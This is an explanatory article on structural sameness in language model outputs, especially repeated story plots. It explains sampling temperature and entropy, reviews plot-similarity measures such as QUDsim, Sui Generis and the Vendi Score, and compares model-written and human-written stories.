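# Structural sameness beneath surface diversity in language model outputs

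## Wording, structure and what sampling varies

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Each prediction is partly random, so repeating a request usually produces a different text. Suppose someone asks a model three times for a short story about a person who works alone. In the first story, Mara, a lighthouse keeper, finds unposted letters from her dead father to the brother he had quarreled with, and she rows ashore to deliver them. In the second, Tomasz is closing down a mountain observatory when he finds tapes that his late mother recorded for her sister, and he drives through the night to play them to her. In the third, Ines, a night archivist, finds a drawer of postcards that her late grandfather never sent to a friend he had let down, and she takes a train to deliver them. The stories share no names or places and almost no phrases,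 but they have the same plot, in which a solitary worker finds a dead relative's unsent message, learns whom it was for, and travels to deliver it.

Researchers usually call this sameness homogeneity or mode collapse. Someone who wants a single story has little reason to mind it, but it matters when people use many outputs together, for instance to train another model or simulate a survey panel.

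### Levels at which texts agree

Two texts can be similar in surface form, layout, content or structure. Surface form is the words and phrases of a text and the grammatical patterns they fit into. Layout covers headings, lists, paragraphing and length. Content is the particular people, places, objects and claims. Structure is the events of a story and their order, the steps of an argument, or the sequence of moves in a conversation, such as a reply that sympathizes, then advises, then asks a question. Rewording a text preserves its structure and most of its content, but content can also change while the structure stays the same, as when a story's lighthouse becomes an observatory.

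*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on literary theory's old division of plot into the *fabula*, the events in the order they happened, and the *syuzhet*, the order in which the story reveals them. Two murder mysteries can have the same fabula even if one opens with the body and the other with the quarrel that led to the murder.

Vocabulary and grammar can vary independently, so a model's text can have a richer vocabulary than human text but a narrower range of grammatical constructions. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) scored news text on a diversity index, which rises with the number of different items and with how evenly they occur. For grammatical constructions, human text scored 3.34 and the models scored between 3.22 and 3.28. For vocabulary, every model except Falcon scored above the human writers. The study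 tested older models.

Outputs can also share a plot while differing in wording. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Kafka story, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way, and collected 100 continuations. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. None of the 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman recommends the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. A vocabulary count would detect the repeated bakery but miss the repeated event of the policeman helping, because that can be phrased in many ways.

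Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDSIM*, changed one idea in a prompt to force a new setting and vocabulary. For example, a boy who pretends to be an astronaut became one who pretends to be a pirate. They describe structure as the series of implicit questions that successive passages answer. Model outputs often followed the same series of questions even when their content differed, and did so more than human writing.

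Studies use the word "structure" for several of these levels, which makes their results easy to misread. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) uses "structural variation" for variation in pairs of adjacent parts of speech, which are sentence patterns. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), "structured output" means JSON, a data format that lets software read a model's answers. Answers were less varied in JSON than in prose, which is an effect of format on content. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) divides measures into those of form (vocabulary and syntax) and those of content (meaning), so a plot and the lighthouse would presumably both fall under content. The measure closest to plot is "structural diversity" in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026), which is the average distance between short outlines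 that a model extracts from the texts.

### How a model produces a sample

The pieces that a model predicts are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z/T) / [sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens]

Each token's probability p is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the text is complete. The completed text is one sample, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

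Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that changing the temperature, T, amounts to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent when T is 1, they have about 99 and 1 percent when T is 0.5, and 75 and 25 percent when T is 2. When T is near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and when T is very high, all tokens become about equally likely. Many users add a cut-off called top-p. At a top-p of 0.9, the program draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability.

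The usual measure of randomness is entropy. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher temperature raises the entropy of a single choice. But the program applies temperature token by token, so they dispute the common belief that raising it must also make whole texts more diverse. In an invented example where it doesn't, the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. A leads to any of 1,024 equally likely endings, and B leads to only one. At a temperature of 1, the finished texts have about 9.5 bits of entropy. At 2, more of the samples go to B and its single ending, and the entropy drops to about 8.3 bits. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which deals with models that choose actions, makes the related practical point that a sequence of tokens drawn from a flatter distribution need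 not be a materially different action.

The probabilities come from training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and then optimizing it for answers that people prefer or that earn a reward. This also concentrates the probabilities on fewer tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average uncertainty. In one series of models saved at successive stages of training, the branching factor for story writing fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after fine-tuning on examples and to 2.17 after preference optimization.

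### One model, several models, one text

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) distinguish within-model sameness, which is similarity among samples from one model, from between-model sameness, which is similarity among samples from different models. Discussions of AI sameness often conflate the two. For their main results, they gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, sampling each model 50 times per request at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They converted each response into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and measured how close the vectors were. Average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of within-model cases and ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 between models.

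Repetition within one model's outputs and similarity between models do not imply each other. One model might always write about an unsent letter and another always about a haunted well, so that each is repetitive but the two differ. Or every model might use the same thirty plots. The similarity figures also need a baseline, because answers to the same request will resemble each other whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original comparison was with responses to unrelated prompts. They find that much of the reported homogeneity comes from answering the same prompt, though a residual effect remains. Embedding similarity also mixes wording, content and structure, so it is unclear from a score of 0.8 how much of the similarity is in the plot.

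Diversity describes a set of texts, while originality describes a single text compared with what others have written. A hundred different stock plots are diverse even though none is original, and a hundred retellings of one startling plot lack diversity even though the plot is original. Xu and colleagues think this distinction explains why user studies disagree about whether models are creative. A reader who sees one output may find it inventive, while someone who has read many outputs from the same prompt recognizes the parts it shares with them.

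### How little of the randomness is plot

Write X for the prompt, Y for the finished text and Z for its plan, meaning its plot or line of argument. Zhang and colleagues start from a standard identity:

H(Y|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + H(Y|X,Z)

H(Y|X) is the entropy of the text given the prompt. I(Y;Z|X) is the part of it that goes with differences in plan, and H(Y|X,Z) is the entropy that remains once the plan is fixed. The plan's part can be expanded:

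I(Y;Z|X) = H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,Y)

This is the entropy of the plan, less any doubt about the plan that remains after reading the text. If a reader can tell the plan from the text, there is no such doubt, and the total becomes a plain sum:

H(Y|X) = H(Z|X) + H(Y|X,Z)

Total entropy is then the entropy of the plan plus the entropy of the wording given the plan. "Wording" has to include everything the plan leaves open, such as names and settings. Zhang and colleagues use this identity for methods that give the model a plan before it writes, but it also holds for a plan extracted from the finished text.

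Now take a model that answers some prompt with one plot 90 percent of the time and with another 10 percent of the time. It need not choose between them at any particular moment; the 90 percent is just the combined probability of every text that has the commoner plot. The entropy of the plan is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

If the story is 300 words long and each word carries roughly one bit, the wording carries about 300 bits. One bit per word is, if anything, a low estimate, because Yang and colleagues report a branching factor of 2.17, which equals about 1.1 bits per token, and English words average slightly more than one token. Yang and colleagues also treat their absolute figures as lower bounds.

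Plot therefore accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the randomness. Three hundred bits correspond to about 10⁹⁰ equally likely wordings, so in practice no two of a thousand samples will have the same wording. Yet about 900 of them will have one plot and about 100 will have the other. Someone who reads only ten has a 35 percent chance of missing the rarer plot.

More generous assumptions hardly change the proportions. A model with a thousand equally likely plots would have a plan entropy of about 10 bits, some 3 percent of the total. An extra tenth of a bit per word adds 30 bits, three times what the model would gain by going from one plot to a thousand. Total entropy and the absence of duplicates are therefore poor guides to the number of plots. Yang and colleagues give an example of the same problem with two-token texts. In one distribution, each token is a coin toss. In the other, the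 first token is one of four equally likely options and determines the second. Both have two bits of entropy and a branching factor of 2, but if the first token determined the plot, the first distribution would have two plots and the second would have four.

The split between plan and wording also depends on how finely one describes the plan. Sorting the hundred Kafka continuations by whether the policeman sends the man away, as he does in the original, gives an entropy of zero. Sorting them into "second left", "second right" and everything else gives about 1.5 bits. Both figures are much smaller than the entropy of the wording, but a claim about the number of plots means little without a definition of what makes two plots different. Extracting and comparing plots and arguments is a separate problem.

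Question answering is a simpler case where the separation has already proved useful. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tried to detect when a model was unsure of an answer. Ordinary entropy counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes, so they grouped answers that imply each other, added up the probabilities within each group, and took the entropy over the groups. This method scored 0.79 at predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They warn that longer passages are harder, since two passages may agree on some statements and differ on others. Long stories likewise fit less neatly with the assumption that a reader can tell the plan from the text.

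*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 in English and Czech and found vocabulary at least as varied at 1 in every case but one. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that temperature had no systematic effect on style. The most direct test of the effect on plot comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had DeepSeek-V3.2 write 20 stories for each of 100 prompts. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 cut the overlap in phrasing between stories from 0.17 to 0.07. The diversity of the outlines extracted from the stories went from 0.21 to 0.20, well within the variation between prompts. Outline diversity rose by 0.02 on debate topics and fell by 0.02 on poems.

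The outline measure reached 0.26 when the model received a different set of keywords for each story, so it can register differences between stories, though the change was small. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared whole narratives by other methods and also found that changing the temperature did little to make them less alike.

Much higher temperatures cause a different problem. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) searched for the temperature at which the open model OLMo's output would be as random as its training data, and found it to be about 1.9. At that temperature, the distribution of texts still didn't match the training data.

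## How structural diversity is measured

Researchers measure structural diversity by replacing each text with a description of its structure, such as a list of events, and then computing a number from the whole set of descriptions. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what the descriptions should include. If they omit endings, two stories that differ only in how they end will count as the same, whatever formula is used. But if they include settings, a story set in a lighthouse will count as different from one with the same plot set in an observatory.

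### Grammatical templates

The most mechanical method replaces words with parts of speech. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) used software to label every word in a corpus as a noun, an adjective and so on. They then searched for recurring sequences of four to eight labels, which they call templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the template determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun, although "a" is the only word they share.

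Shaib and colleagues report the share of texts that contain at least one template and the average number of templates per text divided by the average text length in words. They also compress the sequence of labels with a file-compression program and divide the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a high ratio means low diversity.

Plots and arguments need their own methods of measurement. Templates are patterns of surface form, so rewording a story would change most of them without changing its plot. Diversity at one level is also a poor predictor of diversity at another. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compared sentences by their full grammatical trees and by embeddings of their meaning. Across model outputs, diversity of vocabulary had a correlation of only 0.13 with diversity of grammar and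 −0.14 with diversity of meaning.

### QUDsim: questions that two texts both answer

Namuduri and colleagues' method, QUDsim, compares texts by the implicit questions they answer, which linguists call Questions Under Discussion. GPT-4o first divides each text into single-topic segments without changing the sentences. It then rewrites each segment without names, places or descriptive detail, and generates one or two general questions from the result, such as what legacy a person left behind. It does this without earlier context, so no question depends on an earlier "he" or "it". Finally, GPT-4o searches the other text for every sentence that directly answers each question.

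Let S be a segment of one text and T a segment of the other. For each question q from S, let A(q) be the set of sentences anywhere in the other text that answer it. The similarity from S to T is the share of those sentences that lie inside T, averaged over the questions from S:

sim(S→T) = (1 / number of questions) × [sum over q of |A(q) ∩ T| / |A(q)|]

The same calculation in the other direction gives sim(T→S), and QUDsim is the harmonic mean of the two:

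QUDsim(S, T) = 2 × sim(S→T) × sim(T→S) / [sim(S→T) + sim(T→S)]

For example, the passage in which Mara, the lighthouse keeper, finds her father's letters can be compared with the one in which Tomasz, at the observatory, finds his mother's tapes. Mara's passage might yield two questions, "What does the character find?" and "Who should have received it?" Four sentences in the observatory story answer the first question, and three of them are in Tomasz's passage, which gives 0.75. Two sentences answer the second, and one of them is in his passage, which gives 0.5. The similarity in this direction is the average, 0.625. In the other direction, Tomasz's passage might yield the question "Why did the message stay unsent?" Two sentences in the lighthouse story answer it, and one of them is in Mara's passage, so the similarity is 0.5. The harmonic mean of the two similarities is 2 × 0.625 × 0.5 /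 1.125, or about 0.56.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. Similarities of 1 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.55. This keeps the score low when one text covers a subject at length and the other mentions it only in passing.

Namuduri and colleagues count two segments as a match if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold of 0.20 in both directions. For whole texts, they take the share of segments in each text that have a match in the other, and again compute the harmonic mean. This score ignores order, so they also count runs in which consecutive segments of one text match consecutive segments of the other. Across all pairs, they found an average of 0.33 runs of two segments and 0.02 runs of four, so long shared sequences were rare by this test.

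To validate the method, six linguistics students did GPT-4o's task of finding the answers. Two students worked on each case, and only the sentences that both chose counted. This produced human labels for 3,584 pairs of segments. The researchers used a fifth of the data to set a threshold for each method and the rest to compare the methods. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the method's matches that are also in the human labels) and recall (the share of matches in the human labels that the method finds).

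QUDsim had an F1 of 0.38 against human labels. Asking GPT-4o-mini directly how similar two segments were in structure gave 0.36, and asking GPT-4o gave 0.32. Word overlap scored 0.30 and embeddings 0.29. QUDsim's precision was 0.39 and its recall 0.37, so about six in ten of the matches it reported were not in the human labels, and it missed about six in ten of the matches that humans had labeled.

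QUDsim's advantage over word overlap depends on the kind of text. For obituaries of the same person, which share many facts, word overlap has an F1 of about 0.54 (calculated from its reported precision and recall), compared with 0.39 for QUDsim. For fiction, word overlap falls to about 0.14, while QUDsim falls only to 0.32. QUDsim is therefore most useful for texts that may share a structure but differ in content.

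The students often disagreed with each other. The sentences that two students chose for the same question had an average overlap of 0.45, where 1 would mean identical choices, and the segments containing those sentences had an overlap of 0.56. GPT-4o's overlap with the students was slightly higher, at 0.51 and 0.62. No method could come close to an F1 of 1 against labels this variable. Because the students worked from questions that GPT-4o had written, their labels can be used to test whether GPT-4o finds the answers that people find, but not whether its questions capture what a reader would call the structure. QUDsim is accurate enough to compare averages over many pairs, provided its errors are equally common for each kind of writer, but its result for a single pair is weak evidence that the two texts share a structure.

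### Sui Generis: how often a plot event recurs

Xu and colleagues test whether a model given the same opening would produce the same event again, so they don't need to describe the plot. They cut a story into 50-word segments and, for each j, give the model the first j segments and collect 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then judges whether each continuation contains a plot event similar to the one in segment i, ignoring names, specific objects and dates. The echo rate p(i,j) is the share of continuations that contain a similar event.

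The Sui Generis score of segment i averages the negative logarithms of its echo rates over all the earlier cutting points:

SG(i) = −[sum over j of λʲ ln p(i,j)] / [sum over j of λʲ], for j from 1 to i − 1

λ is 0.9, which gives more weight to echoes from shorter openings, because an event that the model repeats when given only the first lines is more predictable than one it repeats when the story has almost reached it. If the event in a story's third segment recurs in 4 of 20 continuations of the first segment and in 10 of 20 continuations of the first two, its score, which is higher for rarer events, is (0.9 × 1.61 + 0.81 × 0.69) / 1.71, or about 1.2.

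An echo rate of zero has no finite logarithm. The researchers apparently replace zero with one in a million, since the highest score in their published example is 13.82, which is −ln 0.000001. An event that always recurs scores 0, and an event with one echo in 20 at every cutting point scores 3.0. Going from one echo to none therefore adds about 10.8 points, more than three times the difference between those two scores. As a result, a story's average depends mostly on how many of its segments have no echo, which depends on how many continuations the researchers collect. When they had GPT-4 write a story by choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates for each segment, the result matched human scores with 20 continuations per cutting point but fell 6.4 points short of the human story with 100.

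To check the method, Xu and colleagues had four people judge whether 20 pairs of plot segments matched. GPT-4's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average of these judgments, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.07 to 0.46 for measures of repeated phrases. The sample was small, and agreement among the four people was only fair, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

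Four people also rated how surprising they found 159 segments from nine stories by LLaMA-3. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the average rating. Each rater's correlation with the average of the other three was lower, between 0.38 and 0.49. This supports the score as a measure of predictability, which is related to sameness but not identical, because a reader may be surprised by an event that the model produces every time.

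In the most direct check on structure, LLaMA-3 reworded ten human stories while keeping their events. Sui Generis scores fell by an average of 4 percent, while perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the individual words are, fell by 15 percent. The ranking of the stories was also more stable under Sui Generis, though a measure of pure structure would have kept it unchanged. The correlation between the original and reworded versions was 0.75 for Sui Generis and 0.55 for perplexity.

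The score compares one story with other stories a model could produce, so it is closer to a measure of originality than of diversity. Averaged over a model's own stories, it measures within-model sameness. It is also expensive to compute, since a ten-segment story requires 910 model calls, which Xu and colleagues estimate cost about $7.

### Themes, events and outcomes

A language model can also write a short description of each plot for researchers to compare. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), a competition for systems that judge narrative similarity, distinguishes three aspects of a story. The abstract theme is the central problem and motifs, apart from the concrete setting. The course of action is the sequence of events, and the outcomes are how things stand at the end. Two stories can share an outcome, such as a broken object, even if in one a man drops a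 cup on purpose and in the other a man knocks a bottle off a table by accident.

D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 extract these three aspects from each story, combined them in one embedding and compared the embeddings. When people chose which of two stories was closer to a third, this method agreed with them 82 percent of the time. GPT-5 agreed with them 81 percent of the time when it judged the full stories, and two people agreed with each other 86 percent of the time. Extraction therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, and it produces a description that a researcher can read and dispute. However, some content remains. The sample event lists in the prompt contain names and objects, such as Alex and his lost engagement ring, so two embeddings may differ because one story has a ring and the other has a watch.

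People agree far less on difficult cases. Hatzel and colleagues kept only cases on which two language models had disagreed, and their annotators reached an agreement of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement about which aspects had mattered to their choice was close to chance, at 0.05 for theme, 0.07 for course of action and 0.11 for outcomes. The figure for theme is low partly because the annotators marked theme in almost every case, which left little variation to agree about. Choosing by word overlap gave the right story 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best system reached 78 percent, about the accuracy that Hatzel and colleagues estimate for a single annotator.

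### From structures to a number

Once each text has a description, the next step is to measure how diverse the set is. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, divide diversity into three parts, as other sciences already do. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how much the kinds differ from one another. A set of stories with twenty plots is unbalanced if one plot accounts for most of the stories, and low in disparity if all twenty plots are variations on a story about a lost letter.

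The simplest measure is mean pairwise similarity, the average similarity over every pair of texts. Subtracting it from one gives the mean pairwise distance, which Guo and colleagues use to measure diversity in both grammar and meaning.

The effective number answers a more concrete question, namely how many equally common kinds would be as diverse as the observed mix. If p is the share of texts of each kind, it is the exponential of Shannon entropy:

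effective number = exp(−sum of p ln p)

The entropy here uses natural logarithms, but two raised to the entropy in bits gives the same answer.

Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao, is the expected distance between two texts drawn at random from the set, where the same text may come up twice:

Q = sum over all i and j of p(i) × p(j) × d(i,j)

Here d(i,j) is the distance between kinds i and j, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). For n texts, Q equals the mean pairwise distance multiplied by (n − 1)/n, because Q also includes each text's zero distance to itself.

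The Vendi Score extends the effective number to texts that are partly similar. *The Vendi Score* (2022) starts from a table of similarities between every pair of items, with ones on the diagonal. After dividing the table by the number of items, one computes its eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarize how much independent variation the table contains. They add up to one, so they can take the place of the shares in the formula for the effective number:

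Vendi Score = exp(−sum of λ ln λ), where λ now stands for each eigenvalue

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two completely different texts count as 2, and two identical texts count as 1. Two texts with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and count as about 1.75.

Suppose a model writes ten stories with hardly a phrase in common. Eight have the unsent-message plot, one is about a haunted well and one is about a forged will. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639. The exponential of 0.639 is about 1.9, so the ten stories are about as diverse as a set with two equally common plots. The table below compares this set with two others, counting two stories as identical if they have the same plot and as wholly different if they don't.

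| Measure | Plots split 8, 1, 1 | Plots split 4, 3, 3 | Ten different plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Effective number | 1.9 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Vendi Score | 1.9 | 3.0 | 10 |

The 8, 1, 1 set looks much more diverse when the stories are compared by word overlap instead of plot. If each pair of stories has an overlap of 0.05, the mean pairwise distance in wording is 0.95, and a Vendi Score computed from those overlaps is 9.9, so the ten stories count as about ten different texts. The same formula gives a score of about two when the stories are compared by plot.

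The effective number and the Vendi Score agree in the table because the plots are either identical or wholly different. They differ when plots are partly alike. The Vendi Score then has the advantage of not requiring anyone to sort the stories into kinds. Sorting can be awkward when story A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common.

The effective number belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give rare kinds. For the 8, 1, 1 split, the Hill number of order 0 counts the plots and gives 3. Order 1 is the effective number above, 1.9, and order 2 gives 1.5 because it puts more weight on the common plot. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to the rest of this family. A low order is needed to study whether a model ever departs from its most common plot, and a high order to study what most readers will see.

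Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on artificial data and on Wikipedia texts, changing variety, balance or disparity while holding the other two fixed. Mean pairwise distance is the most popular of these measures, but several others did better on all three components. Graph Entropy, which summarizes a network built from the embeddings, did best overall. Mean pairwise distance rises little when variety is already high. With k equally common and wholly different plots, it is about 1 − 1/k, so going from 10 plots to 50 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98.

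Its one practical merit is that its expected value does not depend on the number of texts. An effective number, by contrast, can never exceed the sample size. Ten stories from a writer with 100 equally likely plots would contain 9.6 different plots on average, and ten from a writer with 1,000 would contain almost exactly 10. Telling these writers apart would take a few dozen stories. Fifty stories would contain about 40 different plots from the first writer and about 49 from the second.

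### Abstraction, model judges and length

As with the hundred Kafka continuations, the result depends on the level of abstraction. Suppose the message arrives too late in four of the eight unsent-message stories. A researcher who counts those four as a separate plot gets a split of 4, 4, 1, 1 and an effective number of 3.3. A researcher who keeps the eight together and merges the haunted well and the forged will into "a secret about a house" gets a split of 8 and 2 and an effective number of 1.6.

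Namuduri and colleagues tested how abstraction affects QUDsim by generating questions from one text, with names and details either kept or removed, and checking how many were answerable from another text. In fiction, 58 percent of the specific questions and 75 percent of the abstract ones were answerable. In obituaries, 72 percent of both kinds were. Because the level of abstraction can change the score, a difference between two groups of texts is more convincing if it persists at several levels.

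Many of these methods use language models to judge language models. In the QUDsim study, GPT-4o wrote a third of the model texts, generated all the questions and found the answers. The study found that GPT-4o's texts were the most uniform in fiction and obituaries. They may be, or GPT-4o may be better at matching passages written in its own style. The validation figures are not broken down by author, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Xu and colleagues likewise used GPT-4 both as a writer and as the judge of matching events, and they warn that a weaker judge could make the scores unreliable. A model that writes outlines could also describe unusual plots in familiar terms, which would hide some of the variety in human writing. Repeating the extraction with a model from another developer would expose some of these problems, but not those that all models share.

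Length alone can make texts seem similar, because a longer text has more chances to contain any given pattern. Shaib and colleagues had models write summaries in three genres and compared them with human summaries. The table shows their results for GPT-4o and templates of six parts of speech.

| Genre | Texts with a template: people | Texts with a template: GPT-4o | Templates per 100 words: people | Templates per 100 words: GPT-4o |
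|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 98% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| News | 36% | 91% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Medical evidence | 83% | 96% | 4.9 | 1.1 |

In every genre, GPT-4o's texts are more likely than human texts to contain a template. After the correction for length, this difference almost disappears for film reviews and reverses for medical evidence. News is the only genre where GPT-4o still uses clearly more templates than people.

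Differences in length can also lower similarity scores. The human texts in the QUDsim study averaged 1,216 words and ten segments, against about 455 words and six segments for the models. If each segment could match only one other, a six-segment story would score at most 0.75 against a ten-segment story, even if all six of its segments matched. Namuduri and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the difference they found between people and models. Dividing by length helps with simple counts, but it doesn't correct for the fact that a long story can have a subplot that a short one has no room for. Giving all writers the same word limit is safer.

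### Why every measure needs a baseline

Answers to the same prompt resemble each other whoever writes them, so a similarity score means little on its own. In the earlier example of ten stories with plots split 8, 1 and 1, if the shared prompt gives even stories with different plots a similarity of 0.6, the Vendi Score falls from 1.9 to about 1.6, although no plot has changed. A later section covers how much of the measured similarity between real models comes from the prompt.

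Medical reviews also follow conventions that people learn, which is why 83 percent of the human-written reviews contained a template. If Shaib and colleagues had reported only that 96 percent of GPT-4o's reviews contained one, the rate would have looked like a striking defect of the model.

The choice of baseline can decide the conclusion. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, place the distance between different models' answers on a scale with two reference points:

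N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_inter is the average distance between answers from different models to the same prompt, D_intra is the average distance between answers from one model to the same prompt, and D_random is the average distance between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 if answers from different models are as close as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, the three distances are 0.176, 0.101 and 0.895, so N is about 0.91, close to 1, even though answers from different models are 74 percent farther apart than answers from the same model. N is high mainly because random pairs usually answer different questions and so have little in common. N also uses no human texts, so it cannot show whether people would have given more varied answers.

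A human baseline requires people and models to write to the same prompts under the same limits. Even then, ten stories by ten people are not equivalent to ten samples from one model, because one person who wrote ten stories from the same prompt might also return to a favorite plot. Ten different people are the right comparison if the model is to replace many writers, as in a simulated survey or a training corpus. For a tool that gives one novelist ten ideas, ten ideas from one person would be a fairer standard. Human baselines are also often small. In the QUDsim study, people wrote only ten of the hundred documents.

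### A procedure for measuring plot diversity

The following procedure combines the safeguards above. It is for stories, but steps of argument or conversational moves can take the place of plots.

1. Write down what makes two plots the same before reading any outputs, for instance the same central problem, turning point and ending. Include examples of matches and near misses, and list what does not count, such as names and settings.
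2. Collect at least 20 stories per prompt from each model, over several dozen prompts, with a fixed word limit. Collect human stories written to the same prompts and limit. If there are fewer human stories, draw equally small random sets from the models' stories before computing an effective number.
3. Have a language model outline each story separately, without telling it who wrote the story. Ask for roles instead of names, and for general terms instead of particular objects. Repeat this with a model from another developer.
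4. Compare the outlines for each prompt in pairs, using the written definition. Hide the authors and randomize the order, since people have biases here too: the annotators in the study by Hatzel and colleagues picked whichever story came first 58 percent of the time.
5. Have two people judge a hundred or so of the same pairs from the full stories. Report how often they agree with each other and with the model. If they seldom agree with each other, revise the definition and start the comparison again.
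6. Add pairs with known answers. A story and its paraphrase should match, while a story and a version with the same setting and style but a different turning point and ending should not.
7. Sort the stories into plots and compute the effective number for each prompt, along with the share of stories that have the commonest plot. If many plots are partly alike, use the Vendi Score. Repeat the calculation with a broader and a narrower definition of a plot.
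8. Do the same for the human stories, and report the difference between people and models prompt by prompt. Estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, because stories written to one prompt are not independent. Report word overlap separately, so that readers can see whether the wording and the plots differ in the same way.

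## Stories: people and models given the same prompts

To test whether models' plots vary less than people's, researchers need stories by both that start from the same prompt or opening. They have used three designs. In repeated continuation, a model finishes the same opening many times. In triplet comparison, judges read three stories written from the same prompt and choose which of two is closer to the third. A matched corpus contains, for every prompt, one story by a person and one by each of several models, so researchers can compare the choices each writer made.

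### Continuing the same opening

A helpful policeman and a bakery recur in GPT-4's hundred continuations of Kafka's story. This shows that GPT-4 repeated itself, but with only one human ending for comparison, it doesn't show that a hundred people would have varied more.

Xu and colleagues used 100 human texts in their main experiment. Half were short stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from ideas that others post, and half were Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote their own versions from the same forum prompts or from the first two sentences of each summary. The researchers then gave every segment a Sui Generis score, which is higher when the segment's events seldom recur in a model's alternative continuations.

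Human texts scored higher than the models' texts in both halves. For LLaMA-3, the gap was more than 6 points. To see whether the two models shared plot events, the researchers rescored some of LLaMA-3's stories using continuations by GPT-4. If the models used different events, these scores should have risen toward the human level. They rose by only 0.6 points for the episode summaries and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, so GPT-4 often produced the same events as LLaMA-3.

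The models' stories were also more likely than people's to follow a high-scoring segment with a predictable one, often because the story rushed to a resolution. On a measure of these sharp drops, GPT-4 averaged 11.3 percent for the Reddit prompts and people averaged 3.7 percent. Prompts that led to predictable stories from GPT-4 tended to lead to predictable stories from people too, with a correlation of 0.48.

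The comparison is lopsided because all the alternative continuations come from models. A high score for a human story means that models rarely produce its events, not that people rarely repeat one another. If ten people ended the Kafka story with an arrest, all ten endings would score highly as long as GPT-4 never ended it that way. The researchers also sampled the alternative continuations at a top-p of 0.5, which probably made them more repetitive than what an ordinary user would get.

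GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer models still repeat themselves, at least in content. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* that 11 words recur in 88.3 percent of 20,000 stories by four newer models. Later continuation studies have looked at other aspects of a story.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut human stories off at four points, from 40 to 90 percent of the way through, and had the open model OLMo 32B finish them. Each continuation could then be compared with the author's own ending. The researchers took five continuations from each of four versions of the model, saved at successive stages of training. Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing site.

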